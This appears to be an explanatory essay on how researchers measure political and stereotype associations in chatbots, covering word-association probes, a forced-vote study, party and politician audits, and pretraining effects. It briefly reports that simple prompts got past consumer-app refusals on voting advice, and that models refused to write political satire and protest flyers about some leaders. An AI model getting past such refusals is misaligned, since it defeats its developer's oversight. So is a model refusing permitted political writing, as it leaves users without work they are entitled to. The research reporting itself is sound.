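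Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the task encourages sorting by category. In people, it mainly collects deliberate answers indirectly, and does not detect automatic associations as the reaction-time test is supposed to. A Dutch teacher who detests the stereotype could still get a perfect score, because the puzzle has one obvious solution. The flood probe for Harbour and Meadow is a similar puzzle, with four bad words, four good words and two rival parties. The list that GPT-4 divided perfectly between "white" and "black" is another.

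A high score shows that the model knows the stereotype, because it can't solve such a puzzle without having learned which pairing is conventional. The score doesn't show that the stereotype affects the model's output outside such puzzles.

The explanation fits people better than it fits models. The models' sorting varied more from word to word and prompt to prompt than people's did, and their average scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 0.80. Labels raised the models' scores by 0.36, so perhaps the models did not apply the rule consistently until the prompt stated it. Another result suggests that some sorting had little to do with meaning. When the researchers counted only the Straattaal words that a model could paraphrase correctly, its score fell slightly, so the words it had misunderstood must have been the more stereotyped ones, perhaps because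 they looked foreign.

Adding one sentence of instruction also changed the scores. Models told to answer as someone who uses Straattaal sorted less stereotypically than models with no such instruction, and models told to answer as a non-user sorted more stereotypically. In a separate rating task, every model rated Straattaal more positively than standard Dutch when answering as a user. A chatbot can presumably answer as a Harbour voter or a Meadow voter in the same way. If the tester specifies neither, she measures a default, which is less fixed than the word "holds" suggests.

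### Refusals and mistakes

A test that shows one word at a time and has a correct answer leaves less room for solving the list as a puzzle. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, based such a test on the human implicit association test. Each question showed a model one word and two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and the model had to answer A or B. The pairings followed the stereotype in half of the questions (the congruent condition) and reversed it in the other half (the incongruent condition), with "Female + Career" and "Male + Family".

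A career word belongs with whichever pairing contains "Career", so a model that ignores gender will do equally well in both conditions. If it makes more mistakes when the pairings go against the stereotype, the link between men and careers has probably interfered, much as it slows people's key presses.

Refusals complicate the count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers all 100 congruent questions correctly, answers 90 of the 100 incongruent ones correctly and refuses the other ten. If the tester counts refusals as mistakes, she finds a gap of ten percentage points. Yet the model never gave a wrong answer. Cohen and Kincaid avoid this by estimating two probabilities in turn:

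Pr(valid) ~ block × model × test + (1 | item)

Pr(consistent | valid) ~ block × model × test + (1 | item)

The first is the probability that the model gives a usable answer at all. The second is the probability that a usable answer is the correct one. Both may depend on the block (congruent or incongruent), the model and the subject of the test, and the last term allows for some words being harder than others. The association score is the difference

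ΔP = P(consistent | congruent) − P(consistent | incongruent)

The researchers asked three models 160 questions on each of two subjects. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
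| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

The estimate of 0.086 for Claude amounts to about seven extra mistakes in 80 questions, with an interval of two to fourteen. When Cohen and Kincaid randomly shuffled the labels "congruent" and "incongruent", the estimate fell to about 0.004, so an uneven mix of words doesn't explain the result. They detected no interference for GPT-5, but they don't call this proof of neutrality.

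All three models gave usable answers more than 98% of the time, so separating refusals from the score made little difference here. It would matter more on a sensitive political question. But if a model refuses the questions it would have got wrong, leaving out the refusals makes the association look weaker than it is, so the tester should report both the refusal rate and the score.

The ranking of the models may also reflect their settings, which Cohen and Kincaid left at their defaults. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason before they answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 does so only if the developer using it turns reasoning on.

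### The same model with reasoning switched on

Apsel and Jones measured a drop in score from 0.589 to 0.181 for Claude Opus 4.1 and from 0.413 to 0.130 for GPT. The GPT comparison is weaker because it uses two different models, GPT-4.1, which does not reason, and o3, which does, so part of the drop may come from other differences between them. The small changes for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 to 0.491) and Llama 3.3 (0.462 to 0.461) were not significant.

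Averaged over the models, reasoning reduced the stereotype linking race with guilt the most and the one linking skin tone with bad qualities almost not at all. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people, whereas most readers would recognize that a list about guilt and the words "Black" and "White" is about race. The models may have reduced the associations that looked most like a test of prejudice.

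The researchers leave open whether the bias itself fell or only the score. Reasoning might bring egalitarian values into the answer from the start, or the model might form a stereotyped answer first and then suppress it. In the second case, it could miss a stereotype in a form it doesn't recognise, such as a reference letter that praises one candidate slightly less warmly.

An association score describes a model in a particular setting. The claim that Claude Opus 4.1 holds the association would have been well supported with reasoning off and much less so with reasoning on. Oldenhof and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, so their high scores may not carry over to chatbots that reason by default.

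### From word lists to decisions

Even a stable association matters little if it only shows up in word lists. Bai and colleagues used a second test, the Relative Decision Test, to look for effects on a model's decisions. In one version, the model writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then says which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. A decision that follows the stereotype scores 1 and one that reverses it scores 0, so an unbiased model averages 0.5.

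Over about 26,500 decisions, the average was above 0.5, with a t value of 36. This implies that about 61% of decisions followed the stereotype, a clear but moderate tendency. The models refused about 20% of the decision tests but none of the word tests.

To test whether the two kinds of bias go together, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks and fitted a logistic regression, which relates a score to the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Each one-point increase in the word-association bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (e^0.986). In the published text, the researchers write that the "chance" increases by about 2.68, but the figure applies to odds. If a score of 0 goes with even odds, a score of 1 goes with odds of 2.68 to 1, or a 73% chance, and a more typical score of 0.4 goes with a 60% chance.

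Both tasks were in the same prompt. When GPT-4 chose who should lead the wedding workshop, it had just written "Julia" or "Ben" after a list of words about weddings and offices. A model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers would produce a correlation even if the association had no influence on decisions made in a fresh conversation. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks so they could pair each score with a decision, as a psychologist pairs two results from one person. That aim is reasonable, but combining the tasks makes 2.68 a poor guide to the model's decisions when no word test comes first. They also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word lists, which may limit how well the result applies to real use.

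GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. For example, it agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science. But it still agreed to give an unfavourable role to someone from a marginalised group 85% of the time, compared with 59% for anyone else.

A comparison of 24 models gives less support to the idea that associations predict behaviour. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had the models sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". The models then advised a friend in 17 situations with two options each, such as whether to keep an anonymous $10 or split it evenly. The average association score was 0.87, and the models chose the unselfish option 65.6% of the time. Across the models, the two measures correlated at only 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.57.

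The interval includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one, so this result doesn't prove that associations don't matter. Ten of the 24 models also scored above 0.9, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The word test is close to a vocabulary test, because "selfish" belongs with "self-interest" by definition. Knowing what the words mean evidently didn't determine which option a model chose, since Mistral Nemo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 0.96 but chose the unselfish option 48% and 85% of the time, respectively.

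In an earlier pilot with eight models, those that linked goodness more strongly with others tended to act more selfishly, with a correlation of −0.63. Because there were so few models, the 95% interval was wide, from about −0.92 to 0.13, and the result was compatible with no relationship. With three times as many models, the correlation was weakly positive.

The better evidence comes from content moderation, a job models really do, in which they decide whether online comments are toxic. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied false alarms, meaning comments that a model flagged but people had judged harmless. About half of GPT-4o's false alarms contained no offensive term. To find out what else might cause them, the researchers had models imagine who had written a harmless comment and in what situation. Politics came up more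 in the scenes imagined for comments a model had wrongly flagged than in those for comments it had correctly passed.

They then took 5,000 harmless comments and placed a short introduction before each, saying that someone had made the comment in a discussion about a given topic, and changed only the topic. Compared with a neutral introduction, "republicans" raised GPT-3.5's false-alarm rate by 1.16 percentage points (58 extra false alarms) and "democrats" raised it by 0.38 points (19 extra). The increases were 1.06 and 0.18 points for Llama 3.1, and 0.16 and zero for GPT-4.

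This design keeps the comment fixed and has a right answer, so it comes closer than the other two to showing an effect on an ordinary task. The effect is small, and all three models are out of date. The design also doesn't show what the model has learned about Republicans. Because the cue is a topic, the model may expect rude comments from Republicans or rude comments about them, and each would justify a different complaint.

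### A forced vote and an ordinary question

The gap between forced answers and ordinary ones made the news shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in hundreds of races, and the technology site TechCrunch reported the results on 24 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of that report, Convovo told the models to give one name and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%.

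A recommendation is a stance and not an association, but the test is a forced choice and raises the same doubts. The percentages also leave out some answers, as the counts given by 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, show. Each model answered 1,437 times, three times for each of 479 races:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other candidate | 13 | 24 |
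| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

GPT picked the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 66%. Those leans are still very large, but the 97% figure does not show that each model refused to choose in more than a fifth of its answers, despite the instruction not to hedge.

An OpenAI spokesperson, whom Bot Mutiny quotes from TechCrunch, said that the company designs ChatGPT to be objective by default and that the study had used a developer interface with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation". ChatGPT and Grok both refused to answer the same question in their consumer apps. SpaceXAI did not respond in time.

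The reply is right about what the test measured, but it doesn't invalidate the result. Сизов (2026) explains in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that other companies build their own products on the developer interface, so their customers may encounter the model without the app's restraints. Parikh also said that simple prompts later got past the refusals in the apps, and that the recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. The model therefore seems to have the lean even when the app refuses to answer, but few people asking an ordinary question would see it in this form.

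The Princeton field audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project shows what ordinary users saw when they asked, for example, whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most. Two AI judges found 2 outright recommendations among 576 voting-advice answers, or about 0.3%. In Convovo's test, GPT named a Democrat or a Republican in 77% of its answers.

The two studies differ in interface, wording, races and users' histories, so the whole gap can't be attributed to one cause. The wording alone can't explain it, because the app refused Convovo's prompt too. Some of the restraint must come from whatever OpenAI adds to the app, such as its system prompt.

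The answers can be slanted even when they don't recommend a candidate. The Princeton researchers sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so they could measure how much answers varied under the same setting and subtract that from the difference between settings. The remaining effect of memory was small on average, but individual answers could change a lot. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer with memory off was rated 0, or neutral. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3, the most pro-Democratic rating.

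One of the two AI judges was GPT-6.1, from the same family as the model that picked Democrats in Convovo's test. If a judge had a constant lean, it could distort any claim about how far ChatGPT's answers lean overall. It would not bias the comparison between memory on and memory off, because it would affect both conditions equally.

The forced vote also shows how little we can infer about causes from a score. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen*, a report in a German science magazine, attributes the lean to the models' choice of sources and topics. A follow-up supports this for Grok. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh tried 30 races with web search off and the candidates' names supplied. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24, so sources can't be the whole explanation for GPT. In the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times it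 was asked in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. However, as 林 notes, these runs changed two things at once, because the original question allowed web search but didn't supply names.

Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers had not written and could not see. So the 92% could come from training, search results, hidden instructions or some mixture of these. An association score also doesn't measure what the developer can change or what it checks, so it can't show whether the developer chose the lean, tolerated it or never noticed it.

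### What a sound probe must report

Convovo published its code, every answer, the refusals and the sources the models had found, which is why outsiders could recalculate the percentages. A word-association audit should be at least as open. It should report:

- every probe the testers ran, including those that found nothing, and how they adjusted the threshold for the number of probes
- the full prompts and word lists, how the testers chose the words, and whether they did so before seeing any results
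- the exact model, the date, the interface, the system prompt if they know it, and whether reasoning, search and memory were on
- refusals and unusable answers, counted separately for each party or group
- the size of the association with an interval, and how much it changes with new words, new wording and a different order of options
- how people score on the same task, if the testers want to compare the model with people
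- what the model does with ordinary questions in a separate conversation, if they want to say anything about ordinary answers

An invented report on the Harbour Party that meets these demands might read as follows. The testers fixed 200 probes in advance and ran them on one version of the chatbot in its consumer app, with reasoning on. Fourteen probes passed the 5% threshold, compared with about ten expected by chance, and one passed the stricter threshold of 0.00025. In that probe, the chatbot assigned "corrupt" to Harbour in 71 of 100 usable answers and "honest" to Meadow in 60, which gives a score of 0.71 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.31. It refused to answer another twelve times. When the testers used different words for corruption and honesty, the score was 0.22. Raters who didn't know which party an answer was about then compared 400 ordinary answers on the two parties' records and found no difference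 in tone that they could distinguish from chance.

These results would justify the headline "Chatbot links Harbour with corruption when it has to choose", but not "Chatbot is biased against Harbour voters", and even less "Developer rigged chatbot against Harbour".

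## What audits of parties, politicians and issues have found

Audits of real parties, politicians and policies have reached conflicting conclusions about largely the same chatbots. In June 2026 The Washington Post found that most of them leaned left, but in September a Swedish team found no clear preference for any party. The results differ partly because the audits measure different things.

Suppose an auditor is studying two invented parties, Harbour and Meadow. To measure an association with a name, she could replace "Finch" with "Reed" in a sentence and check whether this changes the model's interpretation. To measure a portrayal, she could request a profile of Finch and judge how flattering it is. To measure a stance, she could request an essay on Harbour's tax plan and check whether the essay supports the plan. Portrayal and stance can differ, since a model might describe Finch warmly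 and still argue against the tax plan.

### Swapping the names

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) is the largest audit of names, with 1.9 billion data points on politicians, countries and companies. For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences with a gap for the name. Each sentence contains enough evidence to settle the answer, whichever name fills the gap. For example, "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties" describes a conflict of interest for any X.

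They filled the gap with each of 984 politicians, from the far left to the far right, and had sixteen models classify the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese. If the answer changes with the name, the model is relying on what it associates with the name. To score this, the researchers gave each label a weight, positive for desirable labels and negative for undesirable ones. For a politician e and a sentence t, they calculated

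s(e, t) = sum over the labels of (weight of the label × probability the model gives it)

δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − average of s over all politicians) / standard deviation of s over all politicians

A politician's score is the average of δ over the sentences. A positive score means the name gets better labels than the average politician's name.

In a hypothetical example, "conflict of interest" has a weight of −1 and "no conflict" has a weight of 1. A model gives "conflict of interest" a probability of 96% for Finch and 94% for Reed, so s is −0.92 for Finch and −0.88 for Reed. If the average s is −0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.02, Finch scores −1 and Reed scores 1, although the model would correctly label both "conflict of interest". The scores therefore show which names a model favours, but not how often a name changes its answer.

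Politicians from the centre to the left averaged 0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Donald Trump had the lowest score (−0.87) and Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had the highest (0.55). Elbouanani and colleagues call the gap between the two groups substantial and give it an effect size of 0.961, but it is less than a tenth of a standard deviation on a single sentence. The effect size is presumably much larger because it compares averages over many sentences, which vary far less than single answers.

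Women averaged 0.075 and men −0.019, a gap as large as the political one. If the left-wing politicians on the list included more women, each gap could partly explain the other. The direction of the political gap also depended on the task. When models judged the intent behind a policy, far-right politicians scored −0.131 and the rest 0.017. When models judged leadership, far-right politicians scored slightly higher than the rest, at 0.017 against −0.003, so an audit using only that task could have reported the opposite lean.

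The researchers also checked whether artificial sentences give misleading results by repeating the test with real news text, tweets and fact-checked statements, edited to remove clues such as gender. For two versions of Llama 3, correlations between the scores from real and artificial sentences ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. This makes the audit more robust evidence than the free-association results for the American parties, which changed with the method of rescaling. But the audit covers only classification by models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT would write about the same people.

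In an earlier study that did include ChatGPT, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) swapped the names of more than 1,300 politicians into sentences from the press and had seven models rate the sentiment towards the person named. According to a summary by their institute, CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, the models rated politicians of the left and centre more positively than those of the right and far right.

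The researchers then replaced the real names with invented ones that matched each politician's gender and country. This halved the bias without making the ratings less accurate. The remaining bias may have come from the gender and country that the invented names still suggested. A company that uses a model to sort news could replace names in this way without retraining the model.

### Describing the person

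In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had models write their own descriptions of people, which leaves more room for differences in emphasis than classifying finished sentences does. In the later journal version, 19 models used the six official languages of the United Nations to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and thinkers born after 1850, according to Dolan's (2026) article *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. Each model then used a five-point scale to rate how positive its own descriptions were. The researchers tagged the people with themes such as human rights or market regulation and compared the ratings.

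Western models tended to be more positive about people linked to human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models favoured people linked to state stability and economic control, and were more critical of Chinese dissidents. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured progressive and environmentalist figures, while Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be "relatively small when considered in isolation".

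Having the models rate their own text is a weakness, because the score depends on both the words a model chooses and how positive it rates them. A model that treats "uncompromising" as praise may use the word freely and then count it as positive. The study's title attributes the differences to the models' creators, but the study compared only what the models wrote. A company's home country also affects which texts it collects and which laws it must obey. The same model's portrayals also changed with the language of the prompt.

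A portrayal can also be one-sided because the model refuses to write anything unflattering. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this in March 2026 by asking ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Five of the places in the test enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the test did not simply compare Western leaders with authoritarian ones.

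The models refused 34% of requests about places that enforce such laws and 14% of requests about other places, even though the requests came from Australia, where none of these laws apply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles all five times, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it said it couldn't criticise Xi "or any other political leader" in material for a protest.

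The overall rates are safer to use than the rates for single models, because the report gives conflicting figures for some models. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests according to the report's text, but 25% of those about Taiwan according to a table. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places despite its strong protection of free speech, so restrictive laws can't explain all the refusals.

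A model can refuse to criticise a leader without praising them. The Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions. When they answered, they were more likely to say users should support the governments of the freer places than the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the freer places. Some answers look more like approval. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, gave a favourable opinion in all 60 of its answers about China's leaders and institutions. The Board says it can't tell whether such patterns come from training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a combination.

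### Taking sides on an issue

The Washington Post asked six models political questions. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a news digest, the newspaper used the developer interface without personalisation and limited answers to 30 words. A second AInauten item adds that the questions drew on research at Dartmouth and Stanford.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The share with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers and only the left-leaning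 side in the other 7%.

The research behind the questions covered 30 topics. The percentages would all fit if the Post asked each model 30 questions once. Each answer would then be worth 3.3 points, and Claude and Grok would differ by one answer. Gemini's gap from the others is too large to dismiss this way.

The earlier research used people as judges. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on 10,007 Americans who compared anonymous answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Gemini as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted, the same two extremes as in the Post's test a year later. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The two tests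 used different judges and model versions, so their agreement is useful evidence, but the tests are not fully independent because the Post drew on the same research for its questions.

The Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more varied writing. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a letter to the editor. Each combination had three versions, which presented the proposal neutrally, as a good idea or as a bad idea. Six models answered all 24,717 prompts, producing 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response supported the proposal, and the researchers converted its labels to a scale from −2 (entirely against) to 2 (entirely in favour).

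With neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on nine, and wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. Grok also differed from the others on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | 1.216 | −0.034 |
| Courts can send children to prison | 1.400 | 0.625 |
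| Sweden introduces a third legal gender | −0.459 | 0.827 |
| Sweden repeals its Gender Recognition Act | 1.922 | 0.789 |

The last two rows also show a problem with the scale. A third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act point in opposite political directions, yet the other five models on average supported both. Under neutral prompts, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The models evidently tend to argue for whatever the prompt proposes. This affects the comparison between models less, because all six received the same prompts, but a model that argues for both left-wing and right-wing proposals will score somewhere in the middle of the scale.

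The Chalmers University of Technology press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) identifies Grok as the exception. But Grok was also in the middle when compared with party positions, at an average distance of 1.49 from each of the centre-left Social Democrats and the Moderates, the main party of the right. The Social Democrats were numerically the closest party for all six models, but none of the differences in distance were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

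The distance measure also favours parties that give mild answers. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero. A perfectly balanced model would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be 1 for each mild answer and 2 for each strong one. It would be closest to the party with the most mild answers, whatever that party believed. The Social Democrats' position in the ranking is therefore weak evidence about the models' politics, even apart from the statistical correction.

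### Combining measures and testing the limits

Some researchers try to avoid depending on one test. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, combined four measures:

- whether a model's vocabulary resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress
- whether its policy recommendations leaned left or right
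- how positively it wrote about 290 public figures
- how it answered three political questionnaires

The vocabulary measure is based on 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in Congress use far more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans use far more, such as "tax increases". Rozado checked it on a million news articles, where it correlated at 0.80 with a separate rating of the outlets' politics. He also points out that some Democratic terms, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday language, which would make ordinary writing look Democratic.

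All four measures placed the chatbots left of centre on average. Rozado standardised the results and averaged them to rank the models, all of which are now old. Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o ranked among the most biased, and an early Grok among the least. The combined score doesn't show how far any model is from neutral, because standardising compares each model with the others in the test. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking.

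These measures describe what a model does by default, whereas *POW* (2025), by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, measured what models will write on request. It used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Models wrote a short essay on each statement, first without a role and then in each of eight extreme roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged how far each essay agreed with the statement. The researchers then calculated how much of the compass the resulting positions covered.

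The share of the political compass that a model would cover ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's default position was well to the left on the economic axis and liberal on the social one, yet it would argue for the widest range of views. DeepSeek-R1's default was near the centre, but it covered only 1.3% of the compass. DeepSeek-R1 would look more balanced in an audit of defaults, while a user who wanted help with a free-market speech might prefer Gemini. Most models rarely produced strongly authoritarian positions, or positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. The test can't show whether they were unwilling or unable.

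Models comply more often when simply asked to argue for one side. When Bruinsma and colleagues called a proposal a bad idea, 97% to 99% of each model's texts argued against it, and when they called it a good idea, 83% to 93% argued for it. These results may differ from Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's partly because the models are newer, but writing against one proposal is also easier than keeping up an extreme role over 62 essays.

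### Why similar models get different verdicts

Depending on the test, Gemini has been among the most left-leaning models, been the most balanced, or leaned slightly right. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) found the slight right lean in *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*. They had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports and compared the summaries with coverage of the same events by left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Most summaries were about equally similar to both.

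| Test | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado: four measures combined | among the most left-leaning | among the most left-leaning | among the least left-leaning |
| Zhang and colleagues: news summaries | slightly left | slightly right | not tested |
| Washington Post, via The Decoder: 30-word answers | 80% only left-leaning | 93% both sides | 40% only left-leaning |
| Bruinsma and colleagues: Swedish writing tasks | mostly balanced on 77 of 107 proposals | mostly balanced on 43 | mostly balanced on 9 |

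The tests used different versions of each model, so some of the differences may be real changes in the models. Others come from the method, partly because the political center varies by country. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 supported a single-payer healthcare system, in which the government pays for everyone's care. This is a left-wing position in the United States, but Sweden has long had tax-funded healthcare. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar test in the United States placed all the models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the models look more centrist in Sweden because Swedish politics is further to the left.

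The country can't be the only reason. In early 2026 a Danish team had chatbots respond to statements from a candidate test, a questionnaire that matches voters with politicians. The team considers the chatbots biased and advises against using them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Denmark's politics is much closer to Sweden's than to America's, so the test probably explains more of the difference in verdict than the country does. A candidate test asks for a position, while a speech or a policy brief can discuss both sides.

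Response length probably matters too. Thirty words leave little room for a second argument, although Gemini usually included one. GPT was the most one-sided model in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one, where it could write several hundred words. None of these studies varied length alone, so they don't show how much of the difference it explains.

The judge is another possible source of error. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, an error that would lead a judge to exaggerate a lean to the left. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini was the most likely of their four models to mistake both left-leaning and right-leaning articles for centrist ones. A judge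 that made this error would miss leans in either direction.

Bruinsma and colleagues used a Gemini model as their judge, but asked it only whether a text supported a proposal, which is easier to judge than whether the text is left-wing. They have prepared 540 responses for people to check, but the check is not finished. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi compared their judge with human ratings on 248 essays and found 90% agreement. Human raters have their own political leans, but a large panel from both parties, as in the American study, at least makes those leans visible.

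The Post, the Oversight Board and the Swedish team all tested models through developer interfaces. The forced vote before the American midterms showed that a company's consumer app may refuse a question that the same company's model answers through a developer interface. The Swedish researchers also point out that their tests did not include a user's earlier conversations, which can affect the answers people get.

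### What holds across methods

The most consistent result is that most models lean left of centre by American standards. This lean appears in Rozado's comparison of vocabulary, policy recommendations, descriptions of public figures, the Post's short answers and ratings by Americans of both parties. The name-swapping audits show the same lean for politicians from many countries. Political questionnaires also show it, though they would be weak evidence alone because small changes in wording can change the answers.

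Grok also differed from other models in several kinds of test. It favoured conservative nationalists in the portrayals, took the conservative side on gender, crime and migration in Sweden, and gave the Post an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test that gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted.

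The size of a lean, the ranking of models and the label "neutral" all depend on the method. So does whether post-training appears to increase or reduce a lean. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models with post-training had weaker associations with names than models without it, though in the same direction. Rozado studied stances and portrayals, and found that chatbots leaned further left than models that had only been pretrained. He cautions that models without post-training often write incoherently, which could hide a lean.

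None of these studies alone shows that a developer intended the result. The case for intent is strongest for Grok. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, says that Grok's texts contain more of Elon Musk's values, and that Musk has stated he wants the model to be closer to his own views. The Decoder notes that Grok's answer on transgender rights matches Musk's public position and infers that someone intervened on that topic. That inference is plausible, but, as with the forced vote, the answers alone can't show what caused them.

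A developer's stated aim also doesn't reliably predict what a model will do. Grok still gave the Post more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab, did the same, although Gab says it built the model with "conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

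## The tools developers have for changing an association

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that assigned "corrupt" to the Harbour Party 71 times out of 100 wants to change that result. Control over an association covers four abilities, and a developer can have one without the others:

- making the association appear in the model's answers
- stopping it from appearing
- removing it from the model, so that no other wording or language brings it back
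- doing any of these without changing anything else

A chatbot that refuses every question about Harbour no longer shows the link to "corrupt", but it may still have that link. The fourth ability depends on side effects, which need separate evidence. Whether developers have the other three depends on the tool they use.

### Choosing the pretraining text

A developer can act earliest on the pretraining text. The match that Ceron and colleagues found between models and their training text did not show that changing the text would change the model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this directly. They took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections:

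- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date
- a random sample of other Chinese web text

They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English, asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics and compared its answers with those of the original model. If the extra text had no effect, the new model's answer would be more favourable to the government about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two collections also raised the share, but by less.

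In one example, the models were asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web text both answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted state media answered that the system is a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

Because the second collection covered the same events, the difference between the first two reflects the government's wording and not just the subject. The effect also survived the English post-training, although that step was not designed to remove it. Adding text to a finished model differs from pretraining a new one on a different mixture, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. But the experiment shows that a modest amount of text can make an association appear.

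Removing an association by filtering the pretraining text is harder. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) presents a multilingual model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, partly by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views on these topics, so Russian web pages disproportionately repeat the state's view. They also point to the European Union's ban on several Russian state-controlled outlets.

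Waight and colleagues found long passages shared with Chinese state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents of a public training collection. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked all such sites would miss the other 88%. Filtering by topic catches more copies, but it may also remove independent reporting on the same events.

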